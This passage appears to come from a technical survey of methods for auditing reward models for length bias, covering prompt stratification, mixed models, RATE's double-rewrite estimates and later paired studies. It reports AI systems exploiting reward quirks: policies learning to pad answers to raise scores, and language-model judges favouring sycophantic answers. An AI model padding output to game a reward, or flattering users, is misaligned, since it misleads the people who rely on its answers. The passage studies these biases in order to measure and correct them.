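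Averaging over prompts can hide reversals, just as pooling responses can. After calibration, the Skywork Qwen 8B model had a within-prompt correlation of −0.138 on AlpacaEval and 0.134 on GSM8K. An audit with equal numbers of prompts from the two sets would average these to −0.002. A policy trained on both sets could still learn to shorten its AlpacaEval answers and pad its GSM8K answers.

An auditor can look for such differences by estimating a slope for each group of prompts $g$:

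$$b_g = \frac{\sum_{x \in g}\sum_i (s_{xi} - \bar s_x)(a_{xi} - \bar a_x)}{\sum_{x \in g}\sum_i (a_{xi} - \bar a_x)^2},$$

where $\bar s_x$ and $\bar a_x$ are the average score and length for prompt $x$. The slope is in points per word, which makes it easy to compare with $\beta$. It also gives more weight to prompts whose answers differ a lot in length. An average of per-prompt correlations, by contrast, counts a prompt whose answers differ by ten words as much as one whose answers differ by five hundred.

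The auditor should choose the groups before seeing the scores and define them only by features of the prompt, such as the type of task or whether the user asks for a short answer. The report should give the slope of reward on length for every group, not just the average, with an interval from resampling prompts. Where quality labels exist, it should also give each group's slope of quality on length, because a positive reward slope is less worrying if longer answers to those prompts are better.

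An equivalence test can require every group's slope to lie within the margin. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the model fails if any group fails, but it needs more data. If an unbiased model has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten independent groups, its chance of passing in all ten is 11%.

The relevant groups may also be unknown. In that case, the auditor can fit a mixed model that lets the slope vary from prompt to prompt:

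$$s_{xi} = \alpha_x + (b + u_x)\,a_{xi} + \varepsilon_{xi}.$$

Here $\alpha_x$ is the prompt's intercept, $b$ is the average slope, $u_x$ is the prompt's deviation from that average, and $\varepsilon_{xi}$ is noise. If $b$ is zero and the $u_x$ are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points per 100 words, about a third of prompts have slopes steeper than 0.5 points per 100 words, positive or negative.

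Listing the slope or correlation for each prompt would exaggerate these differences. With eight responses per prompt, two unrelated quantities have an average absolute correlation of about 0.30 by chance, and with 64 responses the average is still about 0.10. The mixed model estimates this noise separately.

The choice of intercepts can also change the average slope substantially. Lamparth and colleagues fitted mixed models to 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a personal conflict online. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were 73 characters shorter than the others when the fit included intercepts only for the language models, and 125 characters shorter when it also included intercepts for the prompts.

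Most software treats prompt intercepts as random draws unrelated to length, so some of the differences between prompts affect the estimated slope. Subtracting the prompt means before fitting the model avoids this.

### When not to stratify by prompt

Separating prompts is the wrong choice if the reward model will be used to compare responses across prompts. Developers make such comparisons when they filter a large dataset and keep only the highest-scoring responses for training. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how such a filter performs without the differences between prompts. They used 378 prompts, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30% of responses according to each of six reward models. The kept responses had average ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

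Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then estimated each prompt's average score from separate reference responses and subtracted it. The subtraction left the ranking within every prompt unchanged but lowered the average rating of the kept responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In these models, the per-prompt averages therefore carried information about which prompts had good answers.

In a second experiment, they trained small reward models with and without information about each prompt's average rating. The models without it ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% against 75.3% at the larger of two sizes), but the responses they kept had lower ratings.

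For filtering, the pooled correlation with length is therefore the one that matters. If it is 0.3 and reward and length are roughly normal, the top 30% of responses by reward will be about a third of a standard deviation longer than average. This can happen even when the within-prompt slope is zero, because the filter can keep more responses to prompts that call for long answers. Pooled figures can also be appropriate for comparing whole language models over many prompts, as Landesberg notes.

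Stratifying by a property of the response causes other problems. Grouping responses by length removes most of the variation that an audit of length needs, and grouping them by rater approval can create the collider bias described earlier. Stratifying by prompt is safer because the prompt is fixed before anyone writes a response.

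## Estimating the effect of an attribute by rewriting responses

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes the differences between prompts, but the longer answer may still be the better one. An auditor can avoid this problem by having a language model change the length of each answer and then scoring both versions. If the versions differ only in length, the average difference in their scores is the effect of length, but in practice the language model changes other things too.

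### Average treatment effects

Let $W$ be 1 if a response has the attribute, for instance if it is long, and 0 if it does not. Let $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ be the versions of the response with and without the attribute, identical in every other way. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the average treatment effect (ATE) on the score as

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big].$$

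Taking the same average over only the responses that have the attribute gives the effect on the treated (ATT), and averaging over only those that lack it gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). For length, the ATT is the average reward that long answers would lose if they were shorter, and the ATU is the average reward that short answers would gain if they were longer. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point when an answer grows from 100 words to 200 and nothing after that. Doubling a 100-word answer then raises its reward by 1 point, while halving a 400-word answer leaves its reward unchanged. If a policy currently writes short answers, the ATU better predicts whether it will learn to pad them.

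The naive alternative is to subtract the mean score of the short answers from the mean score of the long ones. This difference equals

$$\text{ATT} + \Big(\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(0)) \mid W=0]\Big).$$

The term in large brackets is the gap that would remain if all the long answers were made short. If the content of long answers is worth 0.5 points more, a model that ignores length has a naive difference of 0.5. A model with a naive difference of zero deducts 0.5 points for length, which is the cancellation described earlier for linear scores. With a two-valued attribute, the naive difference is zero exactly when the Pearson correlation is zero, so neither audit detects this cancellation.

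Unlike a correlation of zero, an ATE of zero is at least necessary for invariance. If changing the attribute never changes a score, the average change must be zero.

### Rewriting twice

When a language model rewrites a response to change one attribute, it also corrects typos, tidies the formatting and makes the tone slightly more formal. A reward model may respond to any of these changes, so comparing each original with a single rewrite may give a wrong estimate of the attribute's average treatment effect (ATE).

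One of Reber and colleagues' examples comes from ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The reward model ArmoRM gave a score of 0.113 to a 71-word answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching. The score rose to 0.127 when GPT-4o lengthened the answer to 118 words, and rose again to 0.138 when GPT-4o shortened that longer version to 56 words. The first increase may therefore not have been due to length.

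Reber and colleagues therefore compare only rewritten texts with each other, a design that later studies of newer reward models have also used. Their method, RATE, has four steps:

1. Label each response as having the attribute or lacking it.
2. Have a language model flip the attribute. For length, the instruction begins "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change nothing else", or "shorter" for a long answer.
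3. Have the language model flip the attribute back in the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.

If $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ is response $y$ rewritten to have attribute value $w$, the estimated effect for response $i$ is

$$\hat\tau_i = \begin{cases} R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 1,\\[4pt] R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - R\big(x_i, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 0. \end{cases}$$

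For the stretching answer, this gives $0.127 - 0.138 = -0.011$, while the single rewrite gives $+0.013$. The mean of $\hat\tau_i$ over the $n_1$ responses with the attribute estimates the ATT, the mean over the $n_0$ responses without it estimates the ATU, and the mean over all responses estimates the ATE. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about 60 US dollars.

The error from rewriting only once is easy to work out. Suppose that GPT-4o's polish adds $\delta_1$ points on average to responses with the attribute and $\delta_0$ to responses without it. The single-rewrite ATT is then too low by $\delta_1$, because the polish benefits the version without the attribute, and the ATU is too high by $\delta_0$. The error in the ATE is

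$$\frac{n_0\delta_0 - n_1\delta_1}{n_0+n_1},$$

which is zero if the two groups are equally large and gain equally from the polish. A single rewrite can therefore give a good ATE by luck, even when the ATT and ATU are both wrong.

### The two assumptions

To prove that double rewriting works, Reber and colleagues divide a response into three parts: the attribute $W$, features $Z$ that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and features $\xi$ that it may change, such as grammar. They assume that the rewriter draws new values of $\xi$ from the same distribution whichever way it is changing the attribute. They also assume that these features add to the score without interacting with the rest:

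$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, w, z) + R_{\xi}(x, \xi).$$

If $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ are the values after the first and second rewrites, a response with the attribute has an expected difference of

$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(x,\xi'')] - \mathbb{E}[R_\xi(x,\xi')].$$

The last two terms cancel because $\xi'$ and $\xi''$ have the same distribution, leaving the true effect. If the scores are bounded and the responses are independent, the estimates are unbiased and their error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

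The assumption about direction fails if, for example, GPT-4o adds headings when it lengthens an answer and removes them when it shortens one. RATE would then count the reward for headings as an effect of length.

The same assumption also fails when the first rewrite deletes something that the second cannot restore. In one example testing helpfulness, the original response summarised treatments for anxiety, and GPT-4o's unhelpful version read "There are pills and talking." GPT-4o rewrote responses without seeing the prompt, and its attempt to make this text helpful again just asked for more details. The original scored 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040, so RATE estimates that helpfulness slightly lowers the score for this response. Across the eight examples in the paper's appendix that start from a helpful answer, the average estimated effect of helpfulness is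 0.038 with single rewrites and 0.001 with double rewrites. These examples suggest that double rewriting can hide a real effect, but eight are too few to establish the size of the error.

The assumption of no interaction fails if polish matters more in long answers than in short ones. Suppose length doesn't affect a reward model's score for unpolished text, but tidy formatting adds 0.3 points to a long answer and 0.1 to a short one. RATE compares a polished long answer with a polished short one and estimates the effect of length as 0.2 points. This is correct for text in GPT-4o's style, but not for the original responses.

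### Tests with approximately known answers

For one test, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should not affect the reward at all: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They planted typos in the reviews that did, which gave a rewriter something to correct in one group only. The appendix includes eleven randomly chosen reviews with their ArmoRM scores, four of which start with a vowel. They give the following estimates for the effect of an initial vowel:

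| Estimate | Reviews with an initial vowel | Other reviews | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive difference | – | – | −0.023 |
| Single rewrite | −0.018 | 0.003 | −0.005 |
| Double rewrite | 0.000 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The naive difference wrongly counts the penalty for typos as a penalty on vowels. The single rewrite has the same error in reviews with typos, because GPT-4o corrected some of the typos while changing the first letter. The double rewrite is nearly correct because the typos GPT-4o corrected are absent from both texts it compares. In one review, GPT-4o corrected only the opening sentence and left "aMny ealry reviewers" in the next, yet the score rose from 0.052 to 0.062.

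A second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model. The classifier is very accurate, so making a review longer should hardly change the score it gives. Reber and colleagues built eleven datasets from film reviews. Each had as many long reviews as short ones and as many positive as negative. The share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% in the first dataset to 100% in the last. They give the sample size as 9,374, although the counts in their appendix add up to 9,148.

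Length would have no effect on a classifier that always scored positive reviews 1 and negative reviews 0, but the naive difference in scores between long and short reviews would still rise from 0 to 1 across these datasets. The naive estimate for the real classifier also became large, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

The third test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, where the true effect was unknown. It used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on helpfulness, complexity and other traits. The naive estimate rose as Reber and colleagues made helpful responses more likely to be complex. Both rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite varied less. The single rewrite probably did well because the test had equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful responses, so much of the error from polish could cancel.

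These tests show that RATE resists confounding, but they are weaker evidence that it can find real effects. In both tests with a known answer, the true effect was about zero, so a method that shrank every effect towards zero would also have passed. The HelpSteer test only required a positive and stable estimate. A better check would use a large effect of known size. For example, Reber and colleagues could have rewritten the reviews to change their sentiment, which should move the sentiment classifier's score across almost its whole range.

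### Length effects in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to three public reward models: ArmoRM, FsfairX and OffsetBias. OffsetBias's developers built it to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, including length bias. The naive estimate of FsfairX's length effect was much larger than RATE's, so some of FsfairX's apparent length bias probably came from the audit data, in which longer answers also differed in other ways.

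OffsetBias had almost no length effect left according to RATE, so the redesign worked. But there was less bias to remove than the naive estimate for FsfairX suggests, so a naive before-and-after comparison would exaggerate the improvement. OffsetBias also penalised complex answers, which its developers had not intended. An audit of length alone would miss this. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

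On real data from ELI5, using one rewrite instead of two also gave very different estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU of length. The score distributions for original and twice-rewritten answers looked only slightly different, but their means differed by a large amount compared with the effects under study. An auditor can use this difference as a direct check on the side effects of rewriting, since an answer and its double rewrite are supposed to have the same attribute value.

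### Effects that cancel in the average

An ATE of zero, like a correlation of zero, can result from opposite preferences that cancel out, such as one for long answers about code and one for short answers in casual chat. An audit should therefore report the distribution of effects and the average for each type of prompt, as well as the overall average.

The nine ELI5 examples in RATE's appendix have an average effect of 0.001, but the individual estimates range from −0.011 to 0.010, with five positive and four negative. ArmoRM may reward length in some of these answers and penalise it in others. The differences could also be noise, because each $\hat\tau_i$ includes the difference between two random draws of wording, which averages out only over many responses.

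Running the whole procedure twice for each response would separate variation in the true effects from noise. If the noise in the two runs is independent, the covariance between the two sets of estimates equals the variance of the true effects. A covariance near zero would mean that the true effects hardly vary, even if the individual estimates vary widely.

Another check is to compare the effects with those of edits that should not matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a sentence changed the answer 14.1% of the time, so the result is not evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender. In another experiment, a smaller model decided whether patients could manage their symptoms at home. Its decisions changed in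 6% of cases when paraphrasing altered 5% of the text, and in 14% when paraphrasing altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing an edit with paraphrases that change as much of the text.

When they re-examined a published study of medical decisions this way, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, and none of those were for gender. They caution that paraphrases sometimes change the meaning, which makes the comparison too strict.

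For length, the baseline would be pairs of rewrites that differ in wording about as much as the long and short versions do, but have the same number of words. If scores differ as much within these pairs as between long and short versions, the spread is little evidence of an effect of length. The average difference can still reveal a bias, because averaging cancels random effects of wording but not a consistent preference. Yang and colleagues found such a preference in a model that classified biographies as describing professors or nurses. Changing the subject of a biography to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

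Treating length as either long or short can also hide a nonlinear effect. If a reward model scores 300-word answers highest, a 200-word version and a 400-word version may score the same, making the estimated effect zero. Reber and colleagues suggest thresholds for attributes such as length and leave continuous attributes to future work. One could rewrite each answer once, then rewrite the result at 100, 200, 400 and 800 words. All four versions would have been rewritten twice, and the average score at each length would show how reward varies with length.

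The instruction "longer" also leaves the size of the change to the rewriter. The two versions of the stretching answer had 118 and 56 words, a much bigger gap than between either version and the original. Reporting the average word counts alongside the effect would let readers convert the effect into points per 100 words.

### What it means to change only the length

A rewriter has to add particular words to make an answer longer, and different words can have opposite effects. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge altered answers against ordinary ones. Repeating the same answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, while asking for a more detailed answer raised it above 50%. GPT-4 was a judge here, not a reward model, but a reward model could easily react the same way, and then length would have no single effect.

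Epidemiologists have long argued about a similar problem. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman pointed out that exercise and liposuction can both lower body mass index but may affect mortality differently. They concluded that "the effect of body mass index on mortality" is ill defined unless researchers specify the intervention. The underlying requirement is consistency: how someone comes to receive a treatment does not affect the outcome. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of breastfeeding, which can last for days or months and may or may not include other milk. The remedy is to define the treatment more precisely.

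Critics find this too restrictive. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that researchers could then study only interventions, not whether states such as obesity cause disease. Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that the meaning of a variable's effect doesn't depend on how people change the variable. For example, tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of gas. The effect refers to an ideal intervention that changes only the pressure.

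Pearl's argument works for tyres because the ride depends on the pressure itself. It is harder to apply to length, because a reward model scores the words of an answer, and changing the length always changes the words. Even an ideal intervention has to specify which words to add. Hernán and Taubman's advice is therefore more useful here, and the instruction to the rewriter is part of the definition of the effect.

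Researchers have used quite different definitions:

| Study | How the length changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | A general instruction to make the answer longer or shorter | Everything else |
| Fein and colleagues | A more verbose version of a correct mathematics solution | Correctness |
| Kim and colleagues | Filler, redundant phrases, repeated sentences, paraphrase and changes of format | Meaning |
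| Hu and colleagues, repetition | Three copies of the answer | Information |
| Hu and colleagues, detail | A request for a comprehensive answer | Nothing specific |

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, the paper in the third row, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) argue that changing the length of natural text usually changes its content too. They divided lengths into five bins, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to fit other bins, and used a classifier to remove rewrites that had changed the meaning. They started from 49,861 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. In 47.43% of these pairs, more than half of the rewrites reversed the preference of their reference model, OpenLLaMA-3B.

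This result comes closer to testing padding than RATE's general instruction does, but it has no baseline. If the scores were pure noise, giving one answer in a pair a new score would reverse the preference a third of the time. Kim and colleagues also compared rewritten answers with original ones, so the effects of GPT-4o-mini's polish do not cancel out.

RATE's general instruction may also produce different comparisons for long and short answers. When GPT-4o shortens a long answer, it drops details, and the second rewrite has to restore the length without them, so the comparison is mostly between a short text and a padded one. When GPT-4o lengthens a short answer, it may add useful details that the second rewrite removes. The ATT would then mainly reflect the effect of padding, and the ATU the effect of added useful details, so the two could differ even if the reward model treats long and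 short answers the same way.

When length is the nuisance attribute, the best rewriting instruction adds words without adding anything useful, since a reward for extra detail can be legitimate. A reward model may ignore filler such as "it is worth noting that" and still reward an introduction that restates the question, and a policy in training can use any kind of padding that raises its score. An auditor should therefore test several kinds and report the effect of each separately.

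## Paired tests of current reward models

Reber and colleagues audited reward models from 2024. Two later studies tested other models with rewritten answers, and their results seem to conflict. In one, reward models favoured longer answers far more often than people did. In the other, most of the models penalised long answers, sometimes so heavily that a short wrong answer scored higher than a long correct one.

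### Five attributes and a human yardstick

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used 100 questions to test each of five attributes: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models' answers. Each sycophancy question expressed an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

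GPT-4o answered every question and then, following RATE, rewrote its answer twice, first to add the attribute and then to remove it. Four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public Skywork preference dataset, scored both rewrites. Three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged directly which rewrite was better.

Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online workers judged the pairs for four of the attributes. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those required expert knowledge.

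Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the version with the attribute minus the score of the version without it, and let $h_i$ be 1 if most people preferred the version with the attribute and 0 if not. The study uses two measures:

$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big|\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\big|.$$

Skew is how often the model prefers the version with the attribute, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. The reward models had these averages:

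| Attribute | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Over 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people's | About 50% | 40.6% |

Across all five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in an average of 39.4% of pairs. (The limit for length follows from this average and the other four rows.) The language-model judges disagreed with the human majority most on length and vagueness, and they preferred the sycophantic version 75% to 85% of the time.

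Bharadwaj and colleagues judge a reward model by how well it matches people's choices, so a good model can still respond to the attribute. In the row for structure, the reward models nearly always preferred the structured version, but so did people. Structure therefore has the lowest miscalibration of the five, but it would be the worst if the standard were invariance. A perfectly invariant model would give both versions the same score, so its skew would be zero, and it would disagree with people on about nine in ten structure pairs and a third of length pairs.

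Lists can make an answer easier to read, and a developer may want to reward that. But many of these biases came from raters' tastes, so using human preferences as the standard cannot reveal a bias that people share.

The human majority is also a noisy standard. The paper reports an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three judges choosing at random would average 75%, or slightly less if they could also declare a tie. The rates were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, compared with 85.7% for vagueness. The judges of the length pairs leaned towards shorter answers but hardly agreed on which pairs were exceptions. If they shared only that general preference, a second panel would disagree with the first on about 45% of pairs ($2 \times 0.337 \times 0.663$), which is no better than the reward models did.

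The difference in skew is firmer evidence. With about 90 length pairs that had a clear human majority, the 95% interval for the models' skew runs from roughly 50% to 70%, and the 26-point gap between models and people has a margin of about 14 points. The reward models probably favored longer answers more than people did, but it is less certain that they favored longer answers over shorter ones.

Skew also doesn't measure the size of the differences. If a longer version gains 0.1 points in 60 pairs and loses 1 point in the other 40, the skew is 60% but the average effect is −0.34 points. An audit should report both figures.

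### Correlations in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each attribute between two rewrites correlated with which rewrite was chosen. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models' choices and −0.12 for people's. They describe the attributes as nearly three times as predictive of the models' preferences as of people's. The opposite signs seem more important than this ratio, since the models tended to favour attributes that people tended to reject.

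To find the source, they examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two responses contained a list, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models could have learned from these labels to score both features higher and then exaggerated the preference, much as earlier models did with length.

This explanation works less well for length itself. Length had about the same correlation with human choices in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs, where people chose the shorter version two times out of three. A developer who checked the training labels would therefore have had little reason to expect the models to favor longer answers. The models may have learned to do so indirectly, because longer answers contain more lists and technical terms, or they may have inherited the tendency from the language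 models they were built on.

### Long correct answers against short wrong ones

Fein and colleagues used GSM8K problems, whose answers are easy to check, so they didn't need human judges. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times. From these attempts, the researchers took one incorrect and one correct solution, which were similar in length on average. The same model then expanded the correct solution to nearly three times its length by adding explanation and context.

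Each reward model had to choose between a correct solution and the incorrect one. A model that judged only correctness would do equally well with the concise and verbose versions. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Change in points | Correlation with length, RewardBench 2 |
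|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.611 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.465 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.296 |
| Allen 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.369 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.267 |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers of similar length, but it usually scored the verbose solution higher. The four recent models instead penalized verbosity. The Allen model scored the wrong answer above the concise correct one in 19% of cases and above the verbose correct one in 44%. Every model still scored the verbose correct answer above the wrong one more often than not, so the penalty in the recent models weakened the preference for correct answers without reversing it.

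Fein and colleagues attribute these penalties to training data curated against verbosity. The penalties are the clearest observed case of overcorrection, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Llama may have introduced mistakes while expanding some solutions, and lower scores for those would be correct. The test also used a single rewrite, so the effects of Llama's polish do not cancel out. If polish usually raises scores, the true penalty on length is larger than the table shows, and DeBERTa's bonus is smaller.

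### A positive correlation and a negative effect

All five correlations in the table are positive, including those of the four models that penalised verbosity. The correlations also do not show which of these four had the largest penalty. The Allen model lost the most accuracy but had the second-highest correlation.

The RewardBench 2 figures are pooled correlations, so differences between prompts and differences in response quality can both contribute to them. The same four models had much weaker correlations within AlpacaEval prompts. The mathematics test removes both influences because it varies the length of one correct solution and compares each version with the same wrong answer.

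A developer who relied on the pooled correlation could easily make these models worse. The Allen model's correlation of 0.369 looks like a moderate preference for long answers, and the usual remedy would be to subtract a length term until the correlation reached zero. On GSM8K, this would increase a length penalty that already lowers the model's accuracy by 25 points.

### Why the studies disagree about length

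Reber and colleagues concluded that length bias may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models over-reward length, and Fein and colleagues found that most recent ones under-reward it. The designs differ in several ways:

| Study | Original text | What makes it longer | Reward models | Standard | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | People's answers on Reddit | A request for a longer version, without the question | Three from 2024 | No average effect | Much smaller effects than naive estimates suggest |
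| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o's answers to short questions | A request for a longer version, with the question | Four trained on an early Skywork dataset | Human majority | Longer version wins 60% of pairs, against 34% with people |
| Fein and colleagues | Llama's solutions to mathematics problems | A request for more explanation, steps and context | Four recent models and DeBERTa | Same accuracy at both lengths | Four penalties, one bonus |

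The results of Reber and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues are compatible. Their instructions for changing the length are nearly identical, but one study reports the average size of the effect and the other reports how often it is positive. If the effects on individual answers are normally distributed, the longer version gets the higher reward 60% of the time when the average effect is only a quarter of their standard deviation. People preferred the shorter version, so even a reward model with no length effect would overvalue length by the human standard.

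Bharadwaj and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question, so when it lengthened an answer it could add relevant material as well as padding. In their example, the base answer about the benefits of exercise mentions heart health, muscles and stress, and the longer version adds types of exercise, a duration of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. A reward model that scores the longer version higher may be rewarding the added information, although people mostly did not think such additions improved the answers.

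The conflict with Fein and colleagues is harder to resolve, because the two studies used different models and different rewrites. Each included a Skywork model based on Llama-3.1-8B, but the two models came from different generations and had different training data. Data curation may therefore have turned a mild preference for length into a penalty. The difference in tasks could also explain the conflict. Spelling out every step of a simple sum makes the solution less dense without making it more correct, whereas extra detail may improve an answer to an open question. Hu and colleagues' results fit this second explanation, since GPT-4 favoured added detail but not repetition.

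Scoring both sets of rewrites with both groups of reward models would separate these explanations, but neither study scored the other's rewrites. On current evidence, DeBERTa clearly has the traditional length bias, while the recent models seem to penalise verbose mathematics. It is not known whether they would also penalise longer answers to open questions.

### Training on rewritten pairs

The same rewrites can serve as training data, an approach called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given attribute and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They fine-tuned the reward models to prefer the original chosen response to the altered one, using 500 to 1,000 pairs for each attribute.

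Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in skew between models and people fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The results for individual attributes, with 95% intervals, were less even:

| Attribute | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
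| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The models clearly improved on both measures only for vagueness and jargon. For length, they chose the longer version less often, but the change in their agreement with people could easily be noise. The intervals are probably too wide, since they treat the two sets of scores as independent even though both come from the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for structure and sycophancy to overcorrection, because the original models preferred these attributes no more than people did.

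The training loss makes overcorrection likely. Suppose that the chosen response is better than the rejected one by $d$ points and that the model adds $b$ points for the attribute. The loss on an altered pair is

$$-\log \sigma(d - b).$$

With $d = 1$, the loss is 0.31 if the model ignores the attribute ($b = 0$) and 0.05 if it deducts 2 points for it. The loss keeps falling as the penalty grows, because the attribute appears only in the losing responses. Training on these pairs can therefore push the model past indifference, and the weight it ends up giving the attribute depends on how many pairs there are, how long training lasts and what other data the developer mixes in.

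Crome, a method from Google DeepMind, uses ties as well. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite answers to improve or damage one quality at a time. These pairs teach the reward model what it should respond to. For ties, they attached two answers to an unrelated question, which makes both answers useless. If $\Delta$ is the difference between their scores, the loss on a tie is

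$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

which is 0.69 at $\Delta = 0$ and 1.13 at a difference of 2 in either direction. This term penalises a bonus and a deduction equally, so it does not push the model towards overcorrection.

Crome also does not require developers to name the nuisance attributes in advance. However, the ties cover only irrelevant answers. A reward model could minimize its loss on the ties by giving every irrelevant answer the same low score, and still add points for length when it scores relevant answers to ordinary questions.

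A variant of the method addresses this more directly by rewriting the rejected answer until its content matches the chosen one, then labelling the two as a tie. This variant did best on reWordBench, which tests whether reward models still rank answers correctly after changes that preserve the meaning. The version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. Both versions did better than training without ties.

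With Gemma-2-9B as the base model, Crome was 87.8% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for an ordinary reward model. It also beat RRM on 21 of reWordBench's 23 transformations, which include paraphrases, odd punctuation and irrelevant text. Part of this lead reflects Crome's higher accuracy in general. Its accuracy on the transformed answers was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower, so Crome was only modestly more robust.

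### Training on pairs of equal length

Kim and colleagues found frequent reversals of preference in their test of padding and used them to build training data. When their reference model preferred a long response $A$ to a shorter response $B$, but preferred $B$ once GPT-4o-mini had rewritten $A$ to the length of $B$, they added a training pair in which $B$ beats the shortened $A$. They also had GPT-4o-mini damage the content of responses while keeping the length the same, and trained the model to prefer the undamaged versions. This produced about 412,000 pairs.

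Both kinds of pairs compare responses of similar length. In a linear model, the reward for length then cancels out of the difference in scores, so training on these pairs does not create a length bias but may leave an existing one in place. The labels on the reversed pairs also come from the reference model, not from people. If shortening $A$ removed something useful, the reversal was justified and does not show that the model had preferred $A$ for its length.

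To measure the bias, Kim and colleagues took pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer:

| Reward model | Accuracy where people preferred the shorter answer | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% |
| ODIN, retrained | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| Original, light fine-tuning on the new pairs | 24.8% | 49.7% |
| Original, full fine-tuning on the new pairs | 49.3% | 50.6% |
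| Base language model trained on the new pairs | 50.8% | 48.6% |

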